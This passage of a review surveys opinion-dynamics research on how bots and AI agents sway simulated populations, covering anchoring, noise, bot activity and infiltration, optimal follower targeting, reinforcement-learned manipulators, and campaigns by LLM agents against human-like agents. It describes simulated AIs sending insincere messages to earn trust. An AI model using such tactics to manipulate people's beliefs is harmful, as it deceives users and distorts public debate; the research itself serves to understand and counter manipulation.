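- A conversation sets off further thought, which moves a person's belief in a direction unrelated to the message.
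- A belief changes for reasons that have nothing to do with any conversation, such as private reflection.
- The sender expresses a belief unclearly, or the listener misreads it.

The kind of noise can matter as much as the amount. In the first example, people at 0.3 had to drift for thousands of rounds before they were close enough to accept the bot's message of 0.6. Suppose instead that their beliefs stay put but they misread messages, with a typical error of 0.1. About 16% of the time, a listener will read the bot's 0.6 as 0.5 or less and accept it. Under the rule that Steiglechner and colleagues use, the listener then moves halfway to the belief they perceived, which brings them to about 0.37 on average. From there, they have about a 40% chance of accepting the next message.

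Random variation in a listener's range has a similar effect. If the range varies by about 0.1 from one meeting to the next, the bot again influences the listener about 16% of the time, and the listener moves all the way to 0.45. Either way, the bot needs about six attempts on average to influence someone for the first time. Friends who are still at 0.3 would pull that person back, but they may also misread the bot or listen to it by chance.

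Steiglechner and colleagues simulated 100 people who meet in pairs. They did not include stubborn agents, so their results are about agreement. Enough variation in whom people listen to led to agreement at every range they tried. Random shifts after a conversation helped only when they were small, and agreement broke down once the typical shift exceeded a quarter of the range. Misreading helped in moderate amounts, and it favoured people with extreme beliefs. Someone at the end of the scale can only be misread as more moderate, which makes moderate listeners more likely to accept the message. A bot with an extreme belief might benefit in the same way.

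There is some evidence that people's stated beliefs are noisy. Steiglechner and colleagues cite research in which people gave different answers when asked the same question again, and surveys on climate change in which the weather or season affected the answers. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* comes closer to measuring this noise. It describes online estimation tasks that people repeated under very similar conditions, and uses a control experiment to measure how much of the change in their judgments no model could predict. But people's estimates in such tasks may be easier to change than their political or moral beliefs.

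Experiments on coordination have found that noise can help or hinder a group. Su, Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Shirado and Christakis (2017) in which adding some noisy artificial agents to a network markedly improved the group's coordination. In *Bringing Leaders of Network Sub-Groups Closer Together Does Not Facilitate Consensus* (2024), participants tried to agree on a colour, and false information about neighbours' choices on some of the links between them made agreement rarer and slower. Occasional random moves can free a group that is stuck, but these groups did not need that help, and the noise only misled them. Choosing a colour to match other people is quite different from changing one's mind about an issue.

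In these models, whether noise helps the manipulator depends largely on how large the noise is compared with the range of opinions people will listen to. None of this work measures that ratio, and Goddard and colleagues list estimating both quantities from data as an open question. Asking people the same question twice would not be enough to estimate the noise. In the models, each random shift becomes part of a person's belief and later shifts add to it, which is how a group can drift towards a bot. If a bad mood changes someone's answer on Monday and the old answer is back on Tuesday, the survey will record noise even though the person's belief has not drifted.

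## Does a penalty for changing one's mind, or for saying what one does not believe, limit manipulation?

In opinion-dynamics models, even a small penalty for changing one's mind can greatly reduce a bot's influence. The penalty represents whatever may pull a person back to their old answer a day after they gave an odd one on a bad day. A penalty for saying what one does not believe had a much smaller effect in Digico, and it does not affect a propagandist that believes its own message.

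A listener bears the *belief-change penalty* when it moves away from a belief it holds or held, whereas the sender bears the *belief-violation penalty* in Digico.

### From a cost to a rule

In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published the best-known rule that pulls agents towards their initial beliefs. Proskurnikov and Tempo call these agents "partially stubborn" because they listen to others but still give some weight to their initial beliefs. Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, show that people would follow this rule if they chose the belief with the smallest penalty in each round.

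Suppose a person's initial belief is *s* and the people they listen to now hold the beliefs $x_j$. The cost of moving to a belief *z* is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_j w_j\,(z-x_j)^2 \;+\; \gamma\,(z-s)^2$$

The first term is the cost of disagreeing with others, whose belief weights $w_j$ add up to 1. The second is the cost of leaving the initial belief, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the anchor. The cost is lowest where its slope is zero:

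$$2(1-\gamma)\Bigl(z-\sum_j w_j x_j\Bigr) + 2\gamma\,(z-s) = 0$$

Solving for *z* gives the Friedkin-Johnsen rule:

$$z = (1-\gamma)\sum_j w_j x_j + \gamma s$$

*Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022) uses this form. Bindel and colleagues give the initial belief a weight of 1 and let the other weights add to any total. If that total is 19, the initial belief has one-twentieth of the weight, a 5% anchor. With γ = 0 the rule becomes DeGroot's averaging, and with γ = 1 the person is a stubborn agent. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) states a standard result for values of γ between 0 and 1. If everyone influences everyone else, directly or through others, and people have some anchor, beliefs settle at weighted averages of the initial beliefs.

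The derivation is not evidence that people feel such a cost. It shows only that the rule and the cost describe the same behaviour.

### What a 5% anchor does

Take the population in which everyone starts at 0 and a bot with 1% of the weight stays at 1. Without an anchor, everyone ends at 1. If each person has a 5% anchor, their shared belief *x* changes as follows:

$$x(t+1) = 0.95\,\bigl(0.01 + 0.99\,x(t)\bigr) + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.0095 + 0.9405\,x(t)$$

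The belief stops changing when *x* = 0.0095 / 0.0595, or about 0.16. *Ergodic Randomized Algorithms and Dynamics over Networks* (Ravazzi, Frasca and colleagues, 2013) gives the general formula for final beliefs in such a network. It also shows that if people meet in random pairs, their beliefs keep fluctuating but average out over time to the same values.

A small anchor has such a large effect because everyone has one. When Ann listens to Ben, she hears a belief that his own anchor has already pulled back towards 0. If only half the population had the 5% anchor, those people would end at 0.27 and the others at 0.29, so people without an anchor are protected nearly as much as people with one. If only one person in a hundred had it, the population would end at about 0.95.

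In general, a bot with weight *w* brings a population with anchor γ from 0 to

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,w}{\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,w}$$

| Size of the anchor | Final belief, bot with 1% of the weight | Final belief, bot with 10% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.09 |

An anchor's effect depends on its size relative to the weight people give the bot, so a manipulator can overcome an anchor by getting more attention. In an example from Bindel and colleagues, everyone in a crowd starts with a belief of 0 and listens only to a leader who starts at 1. Each follower gives equal weight to the leader and to their own initial belief, so they all end at 0.5 despite a 50% anchor. If the leader also listens to just one follower, the leader moves to 2/3 and the followers only to 1/3. A bot would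 not listen, so its followers would still end at 0.5.

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* reaches a similar conclusion about groups of language-model agents. Anchors prevent a total takeover and produce a compromise instead, but an attacker can still dominate that compromise if the others give it enough weight. Anchors also make it harder for the group to agree, and a stubborn member who is mistaken can pull everyone else toward its error.

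Anchors make less difference in a short campaign. After 50 rounds, the bot with 1% of the weight has moved people without an anchor to 0.40 and people with a 5% anchor to 0.15. The gap grows after the bot leaves, because people without an anchor stay at 0.40 while anchored people drift back towards 0, halving their remaining distance from it about every 14 rounds.

These figures also depend on the penalty growing with the square of the distance from the initial belief, so that small changes of mind are barely penalized. If the penalty were proportional to the distance, a bot with less than about 2.6% of the weight would move nobody. A bot with 10% would bring everyone to 0.74, further than under the squared penalty. Data on whether people ignore weak pressure completely or give way to it slightly could help to choose between the two versions.

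### Which belief the penalty protects

The penalty has this effect only if it is always measured from the initial belief. If people are instead penalized for moving away from the belief they held in the previous round, the same derivation produces belief inertia, which only delays the bot. With a 5% penalty, the gap halves in 73 rounds instead of 69.

An initial belief that people count only once fades too. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* compares two ways for an agent to combine its initial belief with what it hears. In one, the initial belief counts as much as a fixed number of messages, say 16. After 16 messages it has half the weight, and after about 1,600 it has 1%. In the other, old messages gradually lose their weight but the initial belief does not. This forgetting protects the initial belief by limiting the total weight of the messages. With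 the settings in the paper, an initial belief worth 16 messages permanently keeps 83% of the weight, and one worth a single message keeps 23%.

The same paper contains an accidental test of anchoring against steady one-sided pressure. The agents spoke through language models, and Llama-4-Scout made every statement sound somewhat more opposed to a rail project than the speaker was. Agents with almost no anchor should have agreed on about 0.50, but they drifted to 0.01 as the small errors added up. When the population included strongly anchored agents, beliefs ended close to the values calculated from the equations.

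Like random trust, an anchor protects false beliefs as well as true ones. If the source at 1 were a doctor with the right diagnosis, the patients would still stop at 0.16. An anchor can also help a manipulator who reaches people before they have formed a view. If the bot sets their initial belief at 1, an honest source at 0 with 1% of the weight will only bring them down to 0.84.

### An anchor that moves

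Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SCIOMIND*, use a more elaborate anchor in a simulation where language models play citizens, officials, business people and educators in policy debates. Each agent's belief, on a scale from −1 to 1, changes by the rule

$$b_i(t+1) = (1-\rho_i)\,B_i(t) + \rho_i\,m_i(t)$$

Here $B_i$ combines the agent's current belief with the influence of its neighbours, $m_i$ is the anchor, and $\rho_i$ is the anchor's strength. $\rho_i$ ranges from 0.05 to 0.5 and depends on the agent's simulated personality. Low openness and high conscientiousness increase it.

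If $m_i$ is always the initial belief, this is a form of the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. In ScioMind, however, the anchor comes from the agent's memory and can change. One version averages the old anchor with the agent's current belief, another calculates the anchor from stored memories about the topic, and a third combines the two. A changing anchor is plausible, since people's sense of where they stand shifts over the years, but it could make total capture possible again. Suppose that in the 5% example each person's anchor moves 1% of the way towards their current belief in every round. The population's beliefs soon approach 0.16, then keep rising. The remaining gap to the bot halves roughly every 500 rounds, and everyone eventually ends at 1.

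Yang and colleagues did not include manipulators in their simulation, so they did not test resistance to manipulation. The opposing groups converged on a neutral position without anchoring but stayed apart with it, as the simpler equations would lead us to expect. This is evidence that anchors preserve disagreement, but it does not show that they stop a persistent campaign.

### Changing one's mind or changing one's words

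*Countering Election Sway* (2025) interprets the Friedkin-Johnsen rule differently. Each person has an innate opinion, which is private and never changes, and an expressed opinion, which shifts under peer pressure. On this interpretation, the bot in the 5% example moves people's expressed opinions to 0.16 but leaves their innate opinions at 0. The penalty for departing from *s* then falls on ordinary people when they say something they don't believe. A researcher who saw only public statements could not tell whether the bot had changed any minds.

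Digico avoids this ambiguity because it stores beliefs and messages separately. The belief-violation penalty is λ times the distance between an agent's message and its belief. Bossens and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in their main experiments, then tried four values of λ from 0.01 to 10 with AIs that had every advantage and a fixed belief of 0. The table gives the penalty in views so that it can be compared with the views an agent gets per step, about ten for an average AI and one for an average human.

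| Sender | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with belief 0 sends 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI with belief 0 sends 4 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 4 | 40 |
| Human with belief 5 sends 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |

Under reward-following weights, where listeners come to trust sources that earn high rewards, a thousandfold increase in the penalty, from weakest to strongest, cut the target-belief share from 38% to 30%, or about a fifth of the propagandists' converts. The penalty had no effect under the other three weight updates, including fixed weights, where the propaganda worked best.

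The penalty also gives agents a reason to evolve more sincere messages under all four weight updates. Since the share fell under only one of them, greater sincerity alone does not seem to have protected anyone. The effect must depend on how the penalty changes trust.

### Did listeners detect deception?

Bossens and colleagues conclude that "observing deception in other agents reduces the effectiveness of propaganda". They recommend that people learn to detect deception and that platforms reward users for exposing it.

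However strong the penalty is, an AI whose belief is fixed at 0 does not incur it by broadcasting 0, its propaganda message. If detected deception explains the result, the AIs must have lost trust by sending something other than 0. An AI could send 4 to reach listeners whose beliefs are near 4, earn their trust, and use that trust later when it sends 0. A strong penalty would count heavily against this strategy.

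The published averages imply that the AIs sometimes sent messages that differed from their belief, which could have reduced trust in them. When a fixed belief of 0 was their only special feature, they received 33.7% of the views but 33.4% of the total reward. If they had always sent 0, they would have incurred no penalties, and their share of the reward could not have been lower than their share of the views. The figures suggest that the AIs' messages were on average about 0.6 points further from their beliefs than the humans' messages were from theirs.

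The weight update is a poor model of catching a liar, though. Under this rule, weights never decrease, so a deceptive sender may gain less trust but keeps all the trust it already has. Listeners also do not have to work out who is lying, because the reward already includes the exact distance between the sender's message and its belief. The experiment assumes perfect detection, so it cannot show whether people could detect the lies themselves.

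The listener's own penalty also affects the result, because trust grows by the sender's reward minus the listener's. Suppose a listener gets one view for a message three points from its own belief, and sees messages from a sincere AI with ten views and a sincere human with one. With λ = 0.01, its trust rises by about 9 for the AI and 0.03 for the human. With λ = 10, the listener's own reward falls to −29, so its trust rises by 39 for the AI and 30 for the human. The AI loses almost all of its relative advantage, although neither sender deceived anyone, because the listener's penalty for its own insincerity raises its trust in everybody.

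This may happen often, because the neural network that chooses an agent's message does not receive the agent's belief as an input. A human whose belief keeps changing has to guess which message would match it, while an AI whose belief stays at 0 can learn to send 0 every time.

The penalty might affect propagandists more if the model compared a bot's message with its operator's belief. Digico gives each AI a belief of its own, but a real bot's operator may not believe the bot's message. If the operator's belief were 5, every broadcast of 0 would then lose the AI five views at λ = 1, half of what an average AI earns. A platform could hardly enforce such a rule without knowing what operators privately believe. Fact-checking, which Bossens and colleagues also recommend, avoids that problem because it depends on whether a message is true, but beliefs in Digico are neither true nor false.

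Researchers could test whether the AIs' deception matters by making the AIs send 0 at every step and repeating the four penalty strengths under reward-following weights. If the target-belief share no longer fell, Bossens and colleagues' explanation would be much more convincing. If it still fell by about 8 points, deception by the AIs could not be the reason, since they would be deceiving nobody. A further run that leaves the listener's own penalty out of the weight update would then show whether the listeners' insincerity had caused the fall.

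## How many manipulating agents are needed, and does strategy matter more than number?

In some models, one manipulator is enough to move a population's beliefs, while in others it takes a few percent of all accounts. Whom the manipulators reach and how hard they push can matter more than how many there are. But few studies vary both number and strategy in the same experiment, so most comparisons are between models with different assumptions.

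When people form beliefs by averaging others' opinions, the effect of bots depends on the total weight people give them, not on how many there are. Ten bots that each get 0.1% of everyone's belief weight have the same effect as one bot that gets 1%. The number of bots matters when people count how many others agree with them.

### Bots that make people fall silent

According to Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence theory, people who sense that their view is unpopular keep it to themselves for fear of being isolated. Their silence makes the view look even rarer, so more of its supporters stop speaking. The smaller side may therefore seem to have won if its supporters were more vocal.

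Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, turned this theory into an agent-based model. Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, later used the same rules for people's behaviour. Each person has a fixed opinion, for or against, and a fixed willingness to self-censor between 0 and 1. The person speaks only while their confidence is above that level. At each step, they compare the number of friends who openly agree with them, $n_s$, with the number who openly disagree, $n_o$:

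$$\delta = \frac{n_s - n_o}{n_s + n_o}$$

A running score *s*, which cannot fall below 0, changes by δ at each step, and confidence is

$$\frac{2}{1+e^{-s}} - 1$$

The formula that Cabrera and colleagues print lacks the final −1. This is presumably a misprint, because without the −1 confidence would never fall below 1 and nobody would be silent.

Suppose Ann has eight friends who speak openly, four on each side. Her score is 0.8, which gives her a confidence of 0.38, and her willingness to self-censor is 0.2. While the sides are balanced, δ is 0 and she keeps speaking. Now a bot that never stops posting joins the other side. It is only one voice in nine, but δ is now −0.11 at every step, and Ann falls silent after four steps. Her friends who share her view then have one fewer supporter, which may silence some of them too.

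Small imbalances can have large effects in this model because they add up over time and silent people no longer count. Ross and colleagues found that in a highly polarised setting, as little as 2–4% bots in the network could tip the opinion climate in two out of three cases, depending on the bots' position and the network's density.

The bots' effect may be smaller than two out of three suggests. If the population is evenly split and neither side has better-placed supporters, each side should win about half the time without bots. So if a case counts as tipped whenever the bots' side wins, the bots changed the outcome in only about one case in six.

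An agent's position in the network can matter as much as the number of agents. In simulations by Ross and colleagues, the most central actor determined the final consensus 60–70% of the time. That actor is connected to many people, so many of them include its opinion in the comparisons they make when deciding whether to speak.

The low percentage also depends on the two sides being close in size. When Cabrera and colleagues varied the split in their own version, which had no bots, almost nobody on the smaller side was still speaking when it made up less than about 30% of the population. A few bots might decide which of two equal sides prevails, but they would probably have much more difficulty keeping a 10% minority from going silent.

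Network structure also matters. Cabrera and colleagues found that a minority was more likely to keep speaking when the network had many small communities with few links between them. This suggests that bots concentrated in one community might silence people there without affecting other communities, though the study did not test this.

Opinions in this model are fixed, so the bots don't change the share of humans who hold the target belief. But the silence could last after the bots are removed, because once everyone on one side has stopped speaking, they hear only opposing voices, with or without the bots.

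### Why a quieter bot can persuade more people

In a model where people do change their beliefs, a single bot was more persuasive when it posted less and had fewer contacts. Keijzer and Mäs (2021), in *The strength of weak bots*, wanted to explain why bots' content often spread widely on social media even though bots seemed to have few human contacts and little direct influence on them.

They used a model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod in which each agent has several beliefs. Here there were three, each with three possible answers. An agent sends one of its answers to a neighbour who disagrees with it, and the neighbour adopts it with a probability equal to the proportion of beliefs the two already share. The probability is 2/3 if they share two of the three beliefs and 0 if they share none.

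The simulation has 144 agents in a ring, each linked to its 12 nearest neighbours, and one bot whose answers never change. One of the bot's three answers is "foreign": no other agent holds it at the start, so the researchers can trace its spread. The other two are ordinary answers, because the bot can only persuade agents who share an answer with it. About 44% of the agents initially share neither, so the bot cannot persuade them directly at that point.

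A bot can push too hard. For example, a bot answers X (the foreign answer), A and A to three questions, and Ann's friend Ben answers B, B and C.

| | Ann's answers | Shared with the bot | Shared with Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | B, A, C | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| After one successful message from the bot | X, A, C | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| After two | X, A, A | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

After the first message, Ann can still pass X on to Ben, who will adopt it one time in three. After the second, she and Ben have nothing in common and she can no longer influence him. A slower bot gives Ann more time to talk to Ben between the two messages.

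Keijzer and Mäs varied the bot's activity (its share of all messages sent) and its connectedness (the proportion of agents linked to it). Each took ten values from 5% to 95%, which gave 100 combinations, and they ran each combination 25 times. A run ended when no further message could change any agent's beliefs.

According to the best-fitting regression equation, the foreign answer reached about 94% of the population when the bot was least active and least connected, and about 56% when it was most active and most connected. The equation explains less than half of the variation between runs. Results also varied more in the settings where bots did well on average, so the effect of less active and less connected bots was harder to predict.

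At some settings, the bot's number of contacts mattered less than how active it was. When the bot sent 15% of all messages, linking it to 95% of people instead of 5% raised the figure for persuaded direct contacts from 5% to 73% and lowered the figure for persuaded indirect contacts from 79% to 4%. These figures seem to be percentages of the whole population, so the total fell only from 84% to 77%. Most of the drop among indirect contacts occurs because a bot linked to 95% of people has few indirect contacts left.

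Unexpectedly, a busier bot also persuaded fewer of its own contacts. Keijzer and Mäs think this is because people can later drop the bot's answer. If Ann's friends have also adopted it, they will keep sending it back to her, but if she has grown too different from them, only the bot reinforces it.

The effect held in most of the checks. It was slightly stronger when agents sent each message to all their neighbours at once, as people do on social media. It also appeared in grids, in networks with random links, and in networks where one person can follow another without being followed back. But when the bot was linked only to the one-twelfth of agents with the fewest contacts, a more active bot did better.

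Even the least active bot in the main experiment sent more than seven times as many messages as an average agent, so it was "weak" only compared with other bots. Keijzer and Mäs also measured success only once beliefs had stopped changing, and they acknowledge that a weak bot may take longer to succeed. A manipulator with a deadline, such as an election in three weeks, might therefore still prefer a more active bot.

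Keijzer and Mäs conclude that the number of bots may matter less than it seems, but each of their simulations had only one. A second bot with the same answers would add messages and contacts, so it might well act like a busier first bot and reduce persuasion. Goddard and colleagues found something similar in a different model, where a larger group of radicals sometimes cut itself off from everyone else. Keijzer and Mäs call their own effect a largely untested hypothesis about real platforms.

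### When reach matters most

Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019), in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, found nearly the opposite about contacts. In their simulation, the damage bots did depended mostly on how many humans followed them.

The agents in this model have no beliefs. Each has a news feed of limited length, and at each turn an agent either posts something new or reposts something from its feed. Every post has a quality and an appeal. For human posts the two are equal, while bot posts have zero quality but can still be very appealing. When a human agent reposts, it picks a post with probability proportional to the post's appeal. If a feed contains a bot's post with an appeal of 0.8 and two human posts with an appeal of 0.4 each, the bot's post has a 50% chance of being chosen.

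Lou and colleagues varied how appealing the bots' posts were and the proportion of bots that humans followed, a measure of infiltration. The average quality of posts dropped sharply once humans followed about 1% of the bots. Above that level, making the bots' posts more appealing did little further damage, because low-quality posts were already crowding out the rest.

In a later study by an overlapping team, *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) simulated several manipulation tactics on a network taken from real data. In Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026), a researcher who simulated swarms of fake accounts reports that infiltration was by far the most effective tactic. The article adds that infiltrators can create an illusion of broad agreement within a group, the kind of signal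 that silences people in the model by Ross and colleagues.

The two results differ because accepting the bot's content can reduce a person's influence in only one of the models. In the model by Lou and colleagues, someone who reposts nothing but bot content keeps every follower, and those followers judge each post only by its appeal. In the model by Keijzer and Mäs, each answer that Ann takes from the bot can reduce her influence over Ben.

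The weak-bots result would disappear if Ben adopted Ann's answers with the same probability however little they had in common. The bot would then be a zealot with no opposing zealot, and everyone would eventually hold its answers. Extra messages and contacts would only speed this up.

Which assumption is more realistic may depend on the content. People can share a funny but false video without their friends thinking of them differently, but someone who adopts a conspiracy theory may well lose the trust of friends who don't believe it.

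The two studies also measure different things. The 1% threshold is for polluting feeds with worthless posts, which need not convince anybody. Lou and colleagues' model could reproduce the finding that false and accurate stories were about equally popular on Facebook. With other settings, it could also make false stories more popular, as another study had found on Twitter. Because the model can match either pattern, matching one gives it little support. Lou and colleagues also found that human tweets of articles from unreliable sources increased more than proportionally with bot tweets of the same articles, both on Twitter and in the simulation. Bots may have caused this increase, or they may have picked articles that people were already sharing.

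The two models partly agree that recruiting the people with the most followers is not always the best strategy. Lou and colleagues found that when infiltration was low, bots aimed at popular accounts did slightly more damage than bots followed at random. Above 1% infiltration, the targeted bots did less damage, because the popular accounts' feeds soon filled with worthless posts while many less popular users saw few of them. In the simulations by Keijzer and Mäs, a bot linked to the least-connected twelfth of agents persuaded slightly more people than one linked to the best-connected twelfth. Keijzer and Mäs suggest that this is because people at the edge of a network often belong to small, close groups whose members reinforce one another's new beliefs.

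### Manipulators that choose their audience

The bots described so far follow fixed rules, but other researchers have asked what a manipulator could achieve by calculating its best move. Hunter and Zaman added one stubborn agent with a belief of 1 to a network and asked which people it should recruit as followers. They considered two goals: raising the average belief as far as possible, and bringing as many people as possible above 0.5, a level at which someone might vote or buy a product.

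The manipulator needs to know who follows whom, how often each person posts, and which users are stubborn and what they believe. It doesn't need to know the current beliefs of the people it is trying to persuade, because in this model those don't affect where beliefs eventually settle. Much of the information it needs is public on a platform like Twitter. The hardest part is identifying stubborn users, and Hunter and Zaman assumed that anyone whose tweets were extreme on average was stubborn.

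Their "greedy" method repeatedly adds the follower who would raise the objective most, recalculating after each addition. When the objective is average belief, each new follower adds less the more followers the agent already has, because their audiences overlap. A general theorem guarantees that, under this condition, the greedy method achieves at least 63% of the best possible result. There is no such guarantee when the objective is the number of people with beliefs above 0.5. Checking every user would have taken too long, so the researchers considered only the 1,000 who seemed most influential, which weakens the guarantee.

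They applied the method to two real Twitter networks, one of people discussing Brexit and one of people discussing France's Gilets Jaunes ("yellow vest") protests. With 100 chosen followers, the agent brought 1,197 people above 0.5 in the Brexit network (1.5% of the users who weren't stubborn) and 403 in the French one (1.0%). But far fewer people in the French network started below 0.5. Of those who could still be moved above it, the agent moved about 4% in the French network and under 2% in the Brexit network.

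The greedy method did better than recruiting the users with the most followers, and much better than recruiting those who posted most. It was less consistently better than a ranking that combines activity and reach. In the French network, that simpler ranking eventually matched the greedy method on the number of people with opinions above 0.5.

These numbers are predictions from equations applied to real networks; nobody tested the agent on Twitter. The calculation also assumes that the chosen people will follow the agent, whereas in the model by Lou and colleagues, agents have to gain followers through infiltration. The predicted beliefs are those people would reach after unlimited time.

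### Manipulators that plan or learn

A manipulator can also change its message as people respond. *Steering Opinion through Dynamic Stackelberg Optimization* (Rastgoftar, 2025) models two leaders that do this with 96 ordinary agents. In a Stackelberg game, one side moves first and takes the other side's likely reply into account.

The leaders start at −1 and 1 and try to bring everyone close to 0 while changing their own stated beliefs as little as possible. Rastgoftar calls them stubborn because nobody influences them, although they can change what they state. In each round, the ordinary agents choose how strongly to hold to their initial beliefs. The leaders plan by working backwards from the last round, which requires them to know who listens to whom, everyone's initial and current beliefs, and how people decide how open to be to influence.

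Rastgoftar does not compare this planning with a simpler strategy, so we can't tell how much the planning achieves. The quantity the leaders try to minimize falls to zero during the simulation, but it seems to include only the rounds still to come, so it would shrink near the end anyway. The ordinary agents also want the average belief to be 0, so the model is closer to a group coordinating with its leaders than to people resisting manipulation.

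Chen, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System*, used reinforcement learning to teach a program what manipulators should say. The program tries many actions in a simulation and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward. Two manipulators try to move eight users to a target opinion within 20 steps. Each user has opinions on three businesses, taken from ratings on the review site Yelp, and a recommendation system connects users whose opinions are similar enough. The reward is higher when the users are closer to the target, and it is adjusted for the cost of the messages.

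The program receives every user's opinion at every step. It also needs a simulation to practise in, and a real manipulator would need one that closely matched the platform and its users.

Chen and colleagues compared the program with an evolutionary algorithm that searches for one good sequence of messages. With one version of the recommendation system, the users' average distance from the target was 0.094 under reinforcement learning and 0.143 under the evolutionary algorithm. With another version, the figures were 0.110 and 0.157. Reinforcement learning reduced this distance by about a third, but it took 3,000 rounds of training, compared with fewer than 300 for the evolutionary algorithm.

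The experiment lacks a more basic comparison, with two bots that simply repeat the target. In the first version, the recommendation system connected users up to a distance of at least 1.39, out of a possible 1.73, so almost everyone could hear everyone else. Each user averages ten opinions, two of them from the manipulators, so two stubborn bots would close about a fifth of the remaining gap to the target at each step and 99% of it in 20 steps. A learning program could still do better, for instance by exaggerating at first to pull people faster. But this experiment barely tests what planning might be most useful for, such as moving step by step towards people who would ignore the target message.

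Digico's AIs also learned what to send, but they were rewarded for getting views rather than for changing people's beliefs. None of these studies shows how much a skilled planner would gain against people who adapt, or against a platform that removes suspicious accounts.

### Why a tipping percentage doesn't carry over

The percentages in these studies look comparable, but they count different things:

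| Study | Percentage | What it counts | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | 2–4% | Bots among all accounts | Which side speaks openly |
| Lou and colleagues | 1% | Bots that a typical human follows, among all bots | Quality of the posts in circulation |
| Keijzer and Mäs | 0.7% | The one bot among all agents | How many people adopt the foreign answer |
| Hunter and Zaman, Brexit network | 0.1% | The agent's 100 followers among people who can be persuaded | How many people are above 0.5 |

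Only the first two are thresholds. The bot in the model by Keijzer and Mäs is 0.7% of the agents in every run, whether it sends 5% of the messages or 95%. Converting one percentage into another would require information that the models don't have in common. For example, the threshold found by Lou and colleagues would mean that each human follows about ten bots if there were 1,000 bots, but about one if there were 100.

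Researchers also measure different outcomes. *Agents of Discord* (Lu and Lee, 2024) added political bots with a range of ideologies to a bounded confidence model to study polarisation. Bots that drive two camps further apart could succeed by that measure without converting anyone to a particular belief. A critical number found in a group of language-model agents likewise applies to the outcome measured in that study.

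The same percentage of manipulating agents can give different results even within one model. Digico's AIs were a third of the agents in both the small and the large population, but with every advantage they persuaded 49% of the humans in the small population and only 12% in the large one.

Many models have no tipping point at all, because beliefs shift smoothly as the manipulators gain weight. We can still choose a line, such as a belief of 0.5, and ask how much weight a bot needs to bring people across it. Under averaging with an anchor at 0, the answer depends almost entirely on the anchor:

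| Size of the anchor | Weight the bot needs to bring people from 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11.1% |

A bot with 2% of the weight would bring people with a 1% anchor to 0.66, well past the line. With a 5% anchor, the same people would stop at 0.28.

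## What changes when the simulated people are language models?

Every simulated person so far has followed a written formula. When a bot with 1% of the weight meets people with a 5% anchor, we can calculate that they end at 0.16 and trace the reasons. In many recent simulations, each person is a *human-like agent*, a language model that receives a description of someone and some recent posts, and responds as that person might. Its stance still changes after it reads messages, so it has some kind of belief update, but nobody chose the rule and researchers have to infer it from the agent's behaviour.

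A human-like agent reads sentences instead of Digico's single digits, so researchers can compare a sympathetic argument with a scolding one. They also have to decide how to measure a belief. They can classify the agent's posts, ask it to rate a statement, or look at the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. These methods do not always give the same result.

### Eighty agents against the prevailing view

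In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced rule-based agents with prompted language models. Two of them, David Bossens and Yew Soon Ong, also worked on Digico. The team built 200 human-like agents from the histories of Reddit users, using a dataset that labels each user's stance on a topic as for, against or unclear. Each agent's profile contains the user's initial stance and how much it varied over time. Users whose stance varied more count as easier to persuade.

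The researchers then added 80 AI agents that argued against the most common starting stance, and ran the discussion for 50 rounds. A language model labelled the stance of every post, and these labels stand in for beliefs. The table compares the final target-belief share with the share in runs without these agents.

| Topic | Stance the AIs promoted | Share without AIs | Share with 80 AIs | Gain in points |
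|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% | 33.2 |
| Brexit | For | 8.0% | 29.5% | 21.5 |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% | 12.5 |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5 |

The gain on feminism is one agent in 200. He and colleagues leave it out when they summarise the effects as 12.5 to 33.2 points.

They attribute the differences to the strength of the existing consensus, which they describe as weak on capitalism and strong on feminism. Their own figures fit this poorly, since without the AI agents 89% of the population ended in favour of capitalism and only 80% in favour of feminism. Perhaps the language model argues against capitalism more readily than against feminism, or is more easily persuaded when another agent argues against capitalism. An experiment on real topics cannot separate the effect of the population's consensus from the effect of the model's own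 leanings.

The runs without AI agents raise a similar doubt. On Brexit, the most common starting stance was against, but by the end 81% of the agents expressed no clear stance and only 11% were against. The real Reddit users might have drifted this way too, or the model might have caused the drift. He and colleagues found that agents with profiles followed the users' histories more closely than agents without profiles, though far from perfectly. On a measure of how well agents adopted their assigned stance, where 1 is perfect, profiles raised the score from 0.39 to 0.68.

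### Exposure and headcount

He and colleagues then varied one feature of the campaign at a time, using the abortion topic. With 5 or 20 AI agents among the 200 human-like ones, they detected no effect. An effect began to appear at 40 and grew at 80 and 160. They call this a critical mass. Elsewhere they put the lower limit at one AI per 20 people, although they detected no effect with 20 AIs among 200 people, which is one per ten.

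A campaign of 80 AIs had a substantial effect when they posted every round, a smaller effect when they posted every fourth round, and almost none when they posted every eighth. On that last schedule, the 80 AIs wrote about ten posts per round, about half as many as 20 AIs posting every round. The number of messages may therefore explain much of the apparent effect of the number of AIs.

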